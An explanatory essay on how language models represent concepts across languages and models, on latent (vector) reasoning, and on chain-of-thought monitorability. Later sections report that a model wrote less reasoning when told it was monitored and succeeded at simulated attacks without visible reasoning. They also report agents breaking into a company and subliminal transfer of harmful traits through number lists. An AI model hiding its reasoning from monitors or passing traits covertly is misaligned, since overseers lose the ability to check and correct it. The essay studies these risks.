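Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025) argue in *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?* that models choose their content words in English. They used the logit lens on whole sentences instead of single answers. In a French sentence about a boat, the words for water, lake and sun appeared in English first, while grammatical words such as "du" did not. When the models wrote Mandarin, the English equivalent appeared for 71% of words in Gemma-2-27B but only 41% in Aya-23-35B, which had the most multilingual training of the four models.

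These counts have the same weakness as the earlier logit lens results, so the steering experiment of Schut and colleagues is more informative. They computed a direction for a topic, such as animals, from sentences in one language and added it to the model's activations while the model wrote in another. English directions worked best, even better than those from the language the model was writing in. Schut and colleagues argue that directions from all languages would work about equally well if the space were universal.

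But directions taken from English sentences could also work best if the languages share a space. A model that has read much more English may form a clearer version of the same concept from English sentences, and a clearer direction steers better. In another of their experiments, they mixed activations for the same question about a capital city in two languages. This generally changed the language of the answer without making it wrong, which fits this explanation.

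*The Semantic Hub Hypothesis* (2024) extends the idea of a shared space to arithmetic, images and sound. It proposes that models place inputs with similar meanings near each other, whatever their form, and finds that the logit lens can describe this space in the model's dominant training language. A photograph has no original wording to translate, so the English words the lens gives for it look more like labels for nearby concepts, although a model could in principle caption a picture internally.

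### The opposite of small

Anthropic researchers gathered more detailed evidence by asking Claude for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese and drawing an attribution graph for each prompt. In all three graphs, features for smallness and for opposites led to features for largeness, while separate features tracked the language and helped select the right word. Of the 27 features in the groups the researchers labelled multilingual, 20 were active on all three prompts, but only 10 had enough influence to appear in all three simplified graphs.

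The researchers then changed the three ingredients one at a time:

- They replaced the features for opposites with features for synonyms, which they had found with an English prompt. Claude gave a synonym of "small" in the language of each prompt.
- They replaced smallness with heat, and Claude gave the opposite of "hot" in the right language.
- They replaced the features for the prompt's language, and Claude gave the same answer in the new language.

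The synonym swap required six times the features' normal strength, so it is weaker evidence about how Claude works without intervention. Still, English features had the expected effect in French and Chinese, which would be surprising if Claude processed each language separately.

English did have a special role, in that the features for largeness often had stronger direct connections to English words, while other languages depended more on additional features for saying a word in that language. This could explain why the logit lens shows English in the middle layers, because it skips the later layers, where those additional features have much of their effect. If so, English would be the default output of a shared system rather than the language it calculates in.

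The researchers also compared the features active on paragraphs with those active on their translations. The overlap was largest in the middle layers. It was larger in Claude 3.5 Haiku than in a smaller model, especially between English and Chinese, which use different scripts.

### Maths problems in eleven languages

Naming an opposite takes only a few steps. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied longer calculations in *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners*. They gave 250 school maths problems in 11 languages to three reasoning models with 7, 14 and 32 billion weights. They cut off the written reasoning at different points and asked for the answer immediately. If a model gave the right answer before writing it in its reasoning, it must have done at least the last part of the work in its activations, unless it had memorised the problem.

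They summarise this in a score,

S = ∫₀¹ a(r) (1 − g(r)) dr

where a(r) is the share of problems the model solves after a fraction r of its written reasoning, and g(r) is the share of these solutions that already appear in the text. If a were always 0.6 and g always 0.2, the score would be 0.48. The largest model scored 0.53 in English, 0.45 in Chinese and 0.30 in both Swahili and Telugu. On much harder competition problems, the English score fell to 0.06.

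Some of the early answers came from memory. Liu and colleagues took the problems a model could solve without written reasoning and changed one number in each. In about 30% of cases, at least one of the model's ten answers still matched the answer to the original problem.

The logit lens showed the right answer rising in the ranking at similar layers in every language. Because the answer is the same number in every language, the comparison isn't skewed by the fact that English words may lie nearer to a concept than words in other languages do, but it also can't show whether the model was working in English.

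Liu and colleagues think the reasoning follows an English-centred path, because activations for widely used languages, such as German and Chinese, resembled the English ones more than activations for Swahili or Telugu did. They also compared each language's similarity to English with its average similarity to the other nine languages. That average includes the languages the models handle worst, so German could be as similar to French as it is to English and still appear closer to English in this comparison. They made no interventions that would settle whether the path is English-centred.

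Only part of the internal code is shared across languages. *Choosing the Right Language Mode at Inference Time for Multilingual Reliability* (2026) cites studies of neurons that found a mixture of shared and language-specific activations, with roles that differ between layers. Together, these results fit a model that uses shared concepts with a bias towards English better than one that translates everything into English and back.

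### How to compare two models

The numbers in two models can't match entry by entry, because each model has its own arbitrary coordinates. Researchers therefore compare how the models arrange the same items. In this invented example, model B's vectors are those of model A after a quarter turn:

| | Cat | Dog | Car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | (1, 0) | (0.8, 0.6) | (−0.6, 0.8) |
| Model B | (0, 1) | (−0.6, 0.8) | (−0.8, −0.6) |

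No item has the same vector in both models, but in each model the dot product is 0.8 for cat and dog, 0 for dog and car, and −0.6 for cat and car.

Centered kernel alignment (CKA) turns this comparison into a single score. A program makes a table of the similarities between all pairs of items for each model and adjusts the tables so that every row and column averages zero. With the adjusted tables **K** and **L**,

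CKA = Σ KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ / √(Σ Kᵢⱼ² · Σ Lᵢⱼ²)

The score is 1 if the tables are proportional and should be about 0 if they are unrelated, although with few items it has to be corrected for this to hold. Another measure, neighbour overlap, is based only on each item's nearest neighbours. For example, one can list the ten nearest neighbours of "cat" in each model and count how many are on both lists.

Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) argue in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that the arrangements are becoming more alike. As vision and language models get larger, they increasingly place the same items close together and the same items far apart. Huh and colleagues suggest that the models are approaching a shared statistical model of reality. They named the hypothesis after Plato's idea of a reality behind appearances.

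### Why the scores are in dispute

Larger models can score higher on measures of similarity without their representations being more alike. For example, they usually have more layers, so reporting the best match among all pairs of layers gives them more chances of a high score by luck. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) corrects for chance agreement. After the correction, neighbour overlap still grew with model size, but most of the growth in CKA, which compares overall layout, disappeared. This suggests that as models get larger, they increasingly agree on which things are close to each other, but not on the overall layout.

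Shi, Han and colleagues replied in *From Plato to Aristotle* (October 2026) that the correction itself can remove the trend in CKA when researchers apply it to the best score over many layers. They consider it an open question whether the overall layouts converge.

The result also depends on how closely the similarities have to agree. In *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026), larger vision models generally aligned better when only rough agreement was required. As the requirement became stricter, the alignment weakened and the advantage of larger models faded.

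*Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports that untrained language models are more similar to each other than trained ones are, with a CKA of 0.864 compared with 0.612. It attributes the similarity that remains after training to shared architecture and shared statistics of the training text, not to a common model of reality. Because untrained models score higher, a CKA of 0.6 is not by itself strong evidence that models have learned the same code. But trained models may be similar for a different reason, since training could remove one kind of similarity and create another.

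*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence overwhelming but finds no consensus on what the models converge to. It adds that similarity depends on the data chosen for the comparison as well as on the models. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) warns that alignment may partly be spurious correlation. It recommends studying what representations do in the system as a whole, which similarity scores can't show.

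### Translating one model's vectors into another's

A translation between models is easier to judge than a similarity score, because it either finds the right item or doesn't. *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (2025) presents vec2vec, a method for translating one model's text embeddings, the single vectors that represent whole passages, into another's. It doesn't need paired data, meaning both models' vectors for the same passage. This is possible only if the two collections of vectors have similar shapes, much as someone could line up two star maps by their constellations without knowing any star's name.

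Vec2vec has an adapter for each model and a shared network T, which together bring the vectors into a common space. If **u** and **v** are two models' embeddings of the same passage, and A₁ and A₂ are the adapters, then after training

T(A₁(**u**)) ≈ T(A₂(**v**))

even if **u** and **v** themselves are far apart. In one test, the method translated embeddings into those of a model called GTR. The right passage came first among 8,192 candidates 99% of the time, and the average cosine similarity between the translation and the true vector was 0.80. A simpler matching method reached a similarity of 0.70 but practically never put the right passage first. Its average rank was about 2,774, so a fairly high similarity can go together with a useless translation.

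Vec2vec shows that these embeddings have a common shape but doesn't explain why. Both models turn text into vectors for similar purposes, and similar training text could be enough to explain the match.

### An elephant in half of a photograph

In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, Murphy and Brostow (2026) tested whether directions from one model also have the right effect in another. They compared the J-lens directions of 45 models, including image classifiers, where each direction corresponds to a category instead of a word.

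For 1,456 words, the CKA between language models from different families rose from 0.50 in the first layer to 0.78 in late layers. Shuffling the words reduced it to 0.002. The unembedding vectors alone gave a CKA of 0.64, so a large part of the agreement is already in the output vocabulary. When Murphy and Brostow kept these vectors but reset the layers to random weights, the CKA was 0.57. By this measure, training the layers makes models more alike, unlike in *Convergence Without Understanding*.

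They then looked for a rotation **R** that turns one model's directions into another's as closely as possible, by minimising

Σ ‖**R** **a**ₜ − **b**ₜ‖²

over a set of words t, where **a**ₜ and **b**ₜ are the centred directions for the same word in the two models. In the invented example above, the vectors for cat and dog are enough to find the quarter turn, and the same turn then gives the right vector for car.

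Murphy and Brostow fitted their rotations on 6,000 words and tested them on 300 others. Steering a model towards "dog" should also raise "puppy" more than "carburetor", so they compared how the rotated direction and the receiving model's own direction affected 2,499 other words. In late layers, the rank correlation was 0.72 for rotations and 0.78 for the best linear map, which can also stretch and skew the space. The often-quoted success rate of 92% is the ratio of these correlations, so it doesn't mean that the models are 92% identical.

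The rotations also worked between text and images. Murphy and Brostow took the direction for "elephant" minus the direction for "dog" from Llama-3.1-8B, which was trained only on text. They rotated it into Qwen3-VL-2B, a model that answers questions about images, and added it to one half of a picture with a dog on each side. Qwen's answers then placed an elephant in that half only. Across four language models and 24 pairs of objects, such changes succeeded 92% of the time.

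Qwen had learned from images paired with text, which could explain the match, so Murphy and Brostow repeated the test with 19 image classifiers that had never processed text. The rotated directions pushed towards the right category in all 437 pairings with language models, and they also worked in reverse. But they had only 20% to 23% of the effect of the receiving model's own directions, and two-thirds of the increase was shared with related categories. Image models that had learned without category labels didn't align with language models in this way.

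Copied text can't explain the classifiers' result. But people took the photographs and chose the categories, so the shared structure could come partly from how people divide up the world rather than from the world itself.

It is also unclear why a rotation does almost as well as the best linear map. Murphy and Brostow point out that models rescale their vectors before each step. Without this, one could stretch a model's internal space and adjust its weights to compensate, so the angles between directions would be arbitrary. Rescaling fixes the angles within each model, but it doesn't explain why two separately trained models have similar angles. Murphy and Brostow suggest that the Platonic hypothesis explains the similarity, and they leave testing this to future work.

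### Using one model to read another

A shared geometry could save researchers a lot of work. After labelling directions in one model, they could use a few thousand ordinary words to fit a rotation to another model, transfer the labels, and check them by steering the second model. An attacker with stolen embeddings from an unfamiliar model might also use the shared geometry to translate them into a familiar model's format, then recover the text with a method such as Vec2Text.

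But someone still has to interpret the first model, because a match between two models doesn't show what the directions in either one mean. A rotation also carries over a wrong label as accurately as a right one, so agreement between models doesn't confirm an interpretation.

The main tests by Murphy and Brostow also used only single-token words, for which every language model in the comparison has a J-lens direction. The tests don't show whether a rotation would also map states that don't correspond to a single word, such as the curve that Claude uses to count characters, from one model to another.

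Models that represent the same concepts may still compute with them differently. *Convergence Without Understanding* found that the similarity between models was concentrated in the layers that process the input, and was strongest on hard problems, where their reasoning failed. For example, two models could arrange their representations of Dallas, Texas and Austin identically, even if one works out the capital of Dallas's state in two steps, from Dallas to Texas to Austin, and the other has memorised the answer.

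## Models that reason or exchange messages in vectors instead of words

If two models arrange concepts in similar ways, one could in principle send its vectors directly to the other. But the language models people use in 2026 normally communicate in text, both with users and with the programs they operate. When several agents (models that use tools and act over many steps) share a task, they also write text to each other. Most models write out their reasoning before they answer a hard question. A model does reuse the vectors it stored for earlier tokens, but those vectors stay inside that model.

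### Facebook's negotiators and the beeping phone call

In 2017, newspapers reported that Facebook had shut down two chatbots because they had invented their own language. The story was based on research by Lewis, Yarats and colleagues (*Deal or No Deal?*, 2017), who trained bots to negotiate over books, hats and balls. The bots first imitated 5,808 negotiations between people. One bot then practised against another and was rewarded for the points it won.

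When Lewis and colleagues let both bots learn from this practice, the bots' messages drifted away from human language. The reward counted only points, so bad English didn't lower a bot's reward as long as the other bot responded well to it. To prevent this drift, the researchers kept one bot fixed and gave the other a round of imitation training after every four rounds of practice. The finished bots could negotiate with people, and few people seemed to notice that they were talking to a machine. Even the bots that drifted still wrote in tokens from their English vocabulary, not in vectors or mathematics.

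In the second story, a video from February 2025, two AI agents arranging a hotel booking by phone discover that they are both AIs and switch from speech to beeps. Two software engineers, Boris Starkov and Anton Pidkuiko, built this demonstration, called GibberLink, at a hackathon and programmed the agents to switch. The beeps come from ggwave, an existing free program that turns text into tones, much as a modem does. People designed the encoding, and anyone with ggwave can turn the beeps back into English.

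### Feeding the last vector back in

However, researchers have built models that reason in vectors. They call this latent reasoning, and critics often call it neuralese. The best-known method is Coconut ("Chain of Continuous Thought"), which Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues introduced in *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* (2024).

An ordinary model's last vector, **h**, affects the next input only through the token that the program draws:

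**h** → probabilities → token → embedding → next input

Coconut leaves out the middle:

**h** → next input

The model can then pass a result that it reaches only in its top layers back to the bottom layer as a whole vector, not just as one token. For a school maths problem, the program inserts a marker after the question, and the model passes a vector back in this way six times. The program then inserts a second marker, and the model writes its answer.

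Hao and colleagues trained the model in stages, starting with written solutions. They then replaced the first written step with vectors, then the first two, and so on until no written steps remained. At each stage, they scored the model only on the remaining words, so the vectors had to help it predict those words but didn't have to reproduce the missing steps. Without these stages, Coconut solved 14.4% of the maths problems, no better than a model that answered immediately.

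The experiments used the smallest version of GPT-2 and two main types of problem. GSM8k consists of school maths problems. ProsQA lists made-up facts, such as "every grimpus is a rorpus", and asks which category something belongs to, so the model has to find the right chain of facts among many dead ends.

| Method | GSM8k | ProsQA |
|---|---|---|
| Written reasoning | 42.9% | 77.5% |
| Immediate answer | 16.5% | 76.7% |
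| Coconut | 34.1% | 97.0% |
| Coconut's training, with blank "pause" tokens instead of vectors | 24.1% | 96.6% |

Coconut was also shorter, with about 8 tokens per maths problem compared with 25 for written reasoning.

Hao and colleagues attribute the ProsQA result to the model searching along several paths at once. In one example, they interrupted the model after its first vector and had it write the next step. The most probable word was "lempus", at 33%. After the second vector, the most probable word was "rorpus", at 87%, and the path to "rorpus" doesn't go through "lempus". A model that writes its reasoning would have had to choose one word after the first step.

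The last row of the table counts against this explanation. Pause tokens are the same for every question and pass on no intermediate result, yet they did almost as well on ProsQA. Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026), in *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*, gave stronger evidence against it when they found that removing all the latent steps almost never changed the models' answers to the logic problems. They also trained individual models that could each answer immediately, after latent steps, or after written steps. In these models, Coconut's advantage over immediate answers on logic problems disappeared. The advantage had apparently come from training on worked solutions, which were not used to train the original comparison model.

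On GSM8k, the models did need their latent steps. Written reasoning was still better, though a newer method called CODI came close. With Llama-3.2-1B, Dilgren and Wiegreffe measured 59.4% accuracy for written reasoning, 56.0% for CODI and 35.7% for Coconut. CODI jointly trains a model to reason in words and in vectors, and pushes its internal state just before the answer towards the same vector in both cases. *Reinforcement Learning for Latent-Space Thinking in LLMs* (2025) also describes mathematics as a weak point of Coconut, and notes that training is hard partly because nobody has examples of good latent thoughts.

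### Running the same layers again

A second type of latent reasoning makes the model think longer about each token. Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, divide a model into three parts. The first part, P, turns the text into vectors **e**. The middle part, R, runs as often as the user wants. It starts from random numbers **s**₀ and receives **e** again each time:

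**s**ᵢ = R(**e**, **s**ᵢ₋₁)

After the last loop, the third part turns the result into probabilities for the next token. The model has eight layers, but four of them are in the loop, so with 32 loops a vector passes through 2 + 4 × 32 + 2 = 132 layers.

The model has 3.5 billion weights, and its score on GSM8k rose from 0% with one loop to 34.8% with 32. Geiping and colleagues also trained an ordinary model on the same data, and it scored 1.8% at the point in training where the looped model scored 9.0%. These tests allowed written reasoning, so the loops supplemented it rather than replacing it. The model needed only about eight loops for a test of common sense. When it processed numbers, its vectors sometimes moved in circles from one loop to the next, similar to the circles that other researchers have found in ordinary models doing arithmetic.

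Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models*, trained looped models called Ouro on 7.7 trillion tokens. Ouro learns when to stop looping. After each loop, a small extra network gives the probability of stopping there, and the model stops once the cumulative probability reaches a set threshold. For example, if the probabilities for the first three loops are 10%, 50% and 60%, the cumulative probabilities are 10%, 55% and 82%, so a model with a 70% threshold stops after the third loop.

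The Ouro models have 1.4 and 2.6 billion weights, and on most benchmarks they matched ordinary models with 4 and 8 billion. With all four loops, they do roughly as much calculation as these larger models, so they save storage for weights more than computing time. In controlled experiments, looping made models much better at combining facts, as in questions that take several steps, but it didn't help them store more facts.

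Looping makes a model slower and increases its memory use. *LoopCoder-v2* (2026) points out that each loop adds a full pass through the shared layers for every token, and that standard software stores separate keys and values for each loop. Geiping and colleagues reduced the memory use by letting later loops overwrite the stored vectors of earlier ones, which hardly affected their model's score in a conversation test.

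### How much a vector can hold

Both types of latent reasoning promise to get around a narrow channel. A token from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most

log₂ 100,000 ≈ 16.6 bits,

while a vector of 4,096 numbers with 16 bits each takes up

4,096 × 16 = 65,536 bits,

as much as about 3,900 tokens. It doesn't follow that a model could think 3,900 times as fast in vectors, because both figures are maximums.

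A predictable token carries much less than 16.6 bits. If a model writes "red" with a probability of 84.4%, as in the toy example about Mars, the word carries log₂(1/0.844), or about a quarter of a bit.

The vector takes 65,536 bits to store, but most patterns of those bits are useless to the model. Later layers read a vector mainly through dot products, so they can't use differences that hardly change those products. The features that Anthropic found in Claude 3 Sonnet allow a rough but more realistic estimate. Specifying which 300 of about 12 million features are active at a token takes about 5,000 bits, or the equivalent of 300 tokens. The true figure could be higher, because this estimate leaves out the strength of each feature and any information the features don't capture, or lower, because many features tend to occur together.

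A model that reasons in words can also make up for the limited information each word carries by writing more of them. The results on GSM8k suggest that existing methods for reasoning in vectors don't yet use much of the extra capacity vectors provide.

### Reading latent thoughts

Latent reasoning in small models has turned out to be fairly readable. Dilgren and Wiegreffe applied the logit lens to Coconut's latent steps and listed the top ten tokens for each. In one problem, Carmen takes 10 minutes for a crossword and 5 for a sudoku, and solves 3 crosswords and 8 sudokus. The first list contained 3 and 10, and the next had 30 at the top. Later lists contained 5 and 8, then 40, and finally 70, the correct answer.

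To check this on a larger scale, they searched the lists for every step of a known correct solution. They found a complete solution for 65% to 93% of the correctly answered problems, depending on the model, and for 24% to 36% of the incorrectly answered ones. As a control, they searched for solutions to unrelated problems and found them in 2% to 8% of cases.

These figures count a number as found if it appears in the question. For three of the four models, the share of correct answers with a complete solution fell to between 8% and 17% when every number had to appear in the latent steps. Those models stored mostly the results of their intermediate steps.

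Dilgren and Wiegreffe also tried to reconstruct the reasoning without knowing the solution. They guessed a calculation for each latent step, changed a number in the question and checked whether the decoded result changed accordingly. For Coconut on GPT-2, they reconstructed a full chain for 93% of correct answers when each step had to pass one of three such checks, and for 67% when each step had to pass all three.

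This shows that the decoded numbers follow the question, but not that the model uses them to get its answer. Interventions on a CODI model based on Llama-3.2-1B provide evidence that it does use them. One problem described a team of 3 that recruits 5 people, after which each member recruits 2 more. The solution is 3 + 5 = 8, then 8 × 2 = 16, then 8 + 16 = 24. The logit lens showed 8 at the third latent vector and 16 at the fifth. When researchers replaced these vectors with averages from other problems that had the same intermediate results, accuracy stayed the same. When they used averages from problems with different results, accuracy fell. Replacing the fifth vector in this way sometimes changed the answer to the one that the new number implied, and this happened much more often than when they substituted a random vector.

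In these cases, researchers have identified the intermediate results and explained part of the computation. But both models learned latent reasoning from written solutions, which may have taught them to think in the same steps. The models also had at most about a billion weights and solved school problems whose intermediate results are numbers. The methods may not carry over to other models. When Dilgren and Wiegreffe moved Coconut from GPT-2 to the larger Llama model, the share of reasoning chains they could verify fell by up to 49 percentage points. A model that learned latent reasoning from scratch, on problems that have no standard written solution, could be much harder to read.

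### Sending vectors to another model

Researchers have also let models exchange vectors. *Cache-to-Cache* (Fu et al., 2025) connects two different models. The first reads a text and stores its keys and values. A small trained network converts these into the second model's format and mixes them with the second model's own keys and values. The second model then answers in words. On average, this was about 3% to 5% more accurate than having the first model send a written message, and roughly twice as fast, because the first model didn't have to write anything.

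*Latent Collaboration in Multi-Agent Systems* (2025), by Zou and colleagues, presents LatentMAS, a method that needs no training. Several copies of one model take on different roles, such as planner and critic. Each copy reasons by feeding its last vector back in, as in Coconut, and passes its stored keys and values to the next. Only the last copy writes text. LatentMAS produced 70% to 84% fewer tokens than copies that send each other written messages, ran about four times as fast, and improved accuracy by up to 14.6%.

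These systems work only if each model can use the vectors it receives from another. LatentMAS relies on identical copies of one model, and Cache-to-Cache needs a converter trained for each pair of models. The messages are also large. A model with 36 layers that stores 2,048 two-byte numbers per token in each layer needs 36 × 2,048 × 2 bytes, or about 147,000 bytes, for one token, compared with perhaps five bytes for the written word. The size matters little between two programs on one machine, but a lot over the internet. The messages also contain no text, so a person can't read what the planner sent to the critic.

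### A preference hidden in lists of numbers

Models can also pass on a preference through ordinary text without any human reader noticing. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues told GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, that it loved owls, and had it continue lists of numbers. They removed every answer that contained anything other than numbers and fine-tuned a fresh copy of the model on the rest. The copy named the owl as its favourite animal about 12% of the time before this training and over 60% of the time afterwards.

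Two results suggest that the lists don't spell out "owl" in a secret code. When Cloud and colleagues put the lists into the model's prompt instead of training it on them, its preference didn't change in the same way. The effect also mostly failed to appear when the two models had different starting weights.

An invented example with two weights shows why the starting point matters. A model's preference for owls is 3w₁ + w₂, and its output on number tasks is w₁ + w₂. Training the first copy to love owls changes its weights by (0.3, 0.1), which raises its preference by 1 and, as a side effect, its number output by 0.4. The second copy then learns to imitate only the number output. Gradient descent raises both of its weights by 0.2, which produces the required 0.4 increase in number output but also raises its preference for owls by 3 × 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.8. If the preference in a different model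 were w₂ − 3w₁, training on the same lists of numbers would lower it by 0.4.

Cloud and colleagues proved a general version of this for one small training step. If **Δ** is the change in the first copy's weights and **J** contains the derivatives of its outputs with respect to its weights, imitating those outputs moves the second copy in the direction **J**ᵀ**JΔ**. The dot product of this direction with the original change is

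**Δ** · **J**ᵀ**JΔ** = ‖**JΔ**‖² ≥ 0,

so the second copy never moves away from the first, whatever the texts are about. Actual fine-tuning takes many steps, so the proof alone doesn't guarantee that a preference will spread.

The numbers are therefore training data that happen to push shared weights in a certain direction. The second model doesn't decode them as a message, which makes them different from the private codes that researchers have looked for in the text of natural language autoencoders. This is still a serious safety problem, because Cloud and colleagues passed on harmful tendencies in the same way, and a developer who trains one model on another's output can't rule out such transfer by reading the text.

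### Whether models should reason in vectors

Hao and colleagues argue that language is an inefficient medium for reasoning. Most words in a chain of thought only make the text fluent, while a few require difficult planning, yet a standard model spends nearly the same computation on each. They also cite brain scans in which the language areas stay largely inactive during various reasoning tasks. Geiping and colleagues hope that latent reasoning will include kinds of thinking that are hard to put into words, such as spatial thinking and physical intuition. Their looped models also don't need to be trained on written examples of reasoning.

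*Thinking Without Words* (2026) suggests that models can reason as efficiently in discrete tokens as in vectors. These tokens don't have to be words, so people may not be able to read them either.

The main argument against latent reasoning is about safety. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, argue that models that think in human language give developers a rare opportunity to have people and programs check the reasoning for plans to misbehave. They admit that such checks miss some misbehaviour, and ask developers to consider how their decisions affect how well the reasoning can be checked.

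In July 2026, a swarm of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who led an investigation of the attack, wrote that investigating it would have been much harder without the agents' written chains of thought, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admite que GPT-6 Astra reduce la capacidad humana* (2026).

A written chain of thought doesn't always accurately describe how a model got its answer, and supporters of latent reasoning can cite this in its defense. Zhu and colleagues claim that Ouro's latent steps match its final answers better than written reasoning does. If so, the steps are a more accurate record, but a monitor also has to be able to read them. A written plan to cheat is useful evidence even if the text leaves out much of the computation behind it.

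### Written reasoning in 2026

Developers can lose this evidence even if their models never feed a vector back in as input, because a model may solve more of a problem before it writes anything, or may learn to control what it writes.

In March 2026, the second risk still looked small. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* tested whether models can follow instructions about their reasoning, for example to leave out the word "chromosome" while working on a genetics question. A model that can't do this would probably also struggle to hide a plan. Most of the models succeeded less than 10% of the time, according to The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning*. GPT-5.2 was told to avoid the word "XOR", wrote "Oops" after using it, and then used it four more times.

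Six months later, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) states that Astra is harder to monitor than the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. The Financial Express article *AI can explain how it 'thinks'* gives figures from the system card, OpenAI's technical report on the model. When the reasoning was 750 to 1,250 tokens long, GPT-5.5 Thinking followed instructions about its chain of thought 1.7% of the time, GPT-5.6 Sol 16.1% and Astra 60.9%. Models have less control over longer reasoning, so these scores aren't comparable with scores for much longer texts.

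Astra sometimes wrote less when OpenAI told it that someone was monitoring its reasoning. In some simulated attacks, it succeeded without writing any reasoning, so a monitor could see only its commands to other programs.

OpenAI cautions that most of the evidence comes from tests in which Astra was told to evade monitoring. The company found no sign that Astra hides reasoning inside innocent-looking text, and thinks the risk may be largely limited to tasks that need little reasoning. In a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as its predecessor. But fewer flags are less reassuring if the model is harder to monitor, unless the monitor can detect misbehaviour from actions alone.

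Press reports offered an explanation for Astra's brevity. Fortune (2026) described Astra as using looped transformers, the design that Geiping and Zhu and their colleagues had tested on small models. According to Infobae, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called an earlier report about Astra's technique "confused" but didn't give details, so it is unclear how much of this is true. Constantin (2026) pointed out in *Astra appears to think without showing its work* that Pachocki had co-written the 2025 warning about fragile monitorability. Several safety experts told Fortune that they worried less about Astra than about other companies copying and extending the technique until nobody could follow their models' reasoning.

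In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026), OpenAI expects the trend to continue. Models that predict text better, and models with certain changes to their architecture, can do more reasoning without writing it down. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can increase a model's control over its chain of thought. The March study found that one kind of reinforcement learning greatly reduced this control, so the effect seems to depend on how developers use reinforcement learning. OpenAI calls both measures imperfect. According to Inc. Russia, models with more control over their reasoning weren't always better at evading a monitor.

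Inc. Russia also reports an earlier OpenAI finding that a smaller model that writes out long reasoning can sometimes match a larger one that writes little. The smaller model is easier to monitor, but it needs more computation, which is expensive for a company that answers millions of requests.

Training may also be able to reverse some of the damage. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes an additional training stage that rewards a model when its chain of thought helps a reader predict its output. This stage doesn't require a monitor, so the model has none to learn to fool. Bakker and Anwar tested it on three models whose reasoning had become less monitorable, one of them through training against a monitor, and monitorability improved in all three.

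## Whether activations count as a language

The nickname "neuralese" suggests that a model that reasons in vectors has switched from English to another language. Anthropic's phrase "not in a language we can read" suggests that the activations of ordinary models are a language too. Philosophers have argued for half a century about whether the human mind works in a language of its own, so they have a fairly precise idea of what would make activations a language.

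### What a language of thought requires

In his 1975 book *The Language of Thought*, the philosopher Jerry Fodor proposed that people think in an inner system of symbols distinct from English or any other spoken language. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, he believed he was only making explicit what researchers on vision, learning and language already assumed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Language of Thought Hypothesis* describes a version of the theory in which thinking is a sequence of representations, and the content of a complex representation depends on the content of the simpler ones that make it up.

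A system of this kind needs three things:

- **Reusable symbols.** The same symbol for "dog" has to occur in the thought that a dog is barking and in the thought that a man is feeding a dog.
- **Rules of combination.** "Dog bites man" and "man bites dog" have the same parts, so the difference has to come from how they fit together.
- **Processes that respond to structure.** Anyone who thinks that the dog is wet and the man is angry can conclude that the man is angry. This step depends on the "and", and it works for any two statements.

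Anthropic suggested that Claude has a "language of thought", citing evidence that Claude uses some of the same features in several human languages. That evidence supports only the first item on the list.

Fodor and Pylyshyn, in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), argued that neural networks lack the other two. Their main argument starts from the fact that the ability to think one thought comes with the ability to think related ones. For example, anyone who understands "Jerry loves Paul" also understands "Paul loves Jerry" (Millière and Buckner, *The Philosophy of Language Models*, 2026). A language of thought explains this, because both thoughts use the same symbols and the same rule. A network that simply has one pattern of activity for each thought could have the pattern for one without the pattern for the other. Fodor and Pylyshyn concluded that networks could at most be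 the machinery on which a symbol system runs.

*Systematicity redux* sets out the dilemma this creates for defenders of networks. A network that can't explain these families of abilities is inadequate as a theory of the mind, and one that explains them by implementing a language of thought is no alternative to Fodor's theory. But the second outcome would mean that activations are a language.

### "Dog bites man" in four numbers

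The cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky replied that vectors can have structure too. In 1990 he published a method that uses an operation called the tensor product to represent each word together with its role in the sentence.

Suppose "dog" is the vector (3, 1) and "man" is (1, 2). Adding them gives (4, 3) whoever does the biting. To keep the two sentences apart, we also give each role a vector, for example (0.6, 0.8) for the biter and (0.8, −0.6) for the bitten. The tensor product, written ⊗, multiplies every number in the word's vector by every number in the role's vector:

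dog ⊗ biter = (3 × 0.6, 3 × 0.8, 1 × 0.6, 1 × 0.8) = (1.8, 2.4, 0.6, 0.8)

A sentence is the sum of these products. The verb is the same in both sentences, so the example leaves it out.

| Sentence | How to build it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Dog bites man | dog ⊗ biter + man ⊗ bitten | (2.6, 1.8, 2.2, −0.4) |
| Man bites dog | man ⊗ biter + dog ⊗ bitten | (3, −1, 2, 1) |

To find out who bites in the first sentence, we take the dot product of each half of the result with the vector for the biter:

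2.6 × 0.6 + 1.8 × 0.8 = 3

2.2 × 0.6 − 0.4 × 0.8 = 1

This gives (3, 1), the vector for "dog". The same calculation on the second sentence gives (1, 2), the vector for "man". The calculation works for any word in either role, so a network that uses it for one sentence can also use it for the other.

Fodor and Brian McLaughlin answered in 1990 that such a vector doesn't really contain its parts. Whoever writes "dog bites man" also writes "dog", but the vector for "dog", (3, 1), appears nowhere in (2.6, 1.8, 2.2, −0.4), so they denied that it could cause anything. They also objected that Smolensky had shown only that a network can treat related thoughts alike, while a theory of the mind has to explain why this must happen. The first objection is weaker, because a later layer can recover "dog" with a few dot products and act on the result, so the structure can affect what the network does. The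 second is stronger, because whether a particular network works this way depends on its training.

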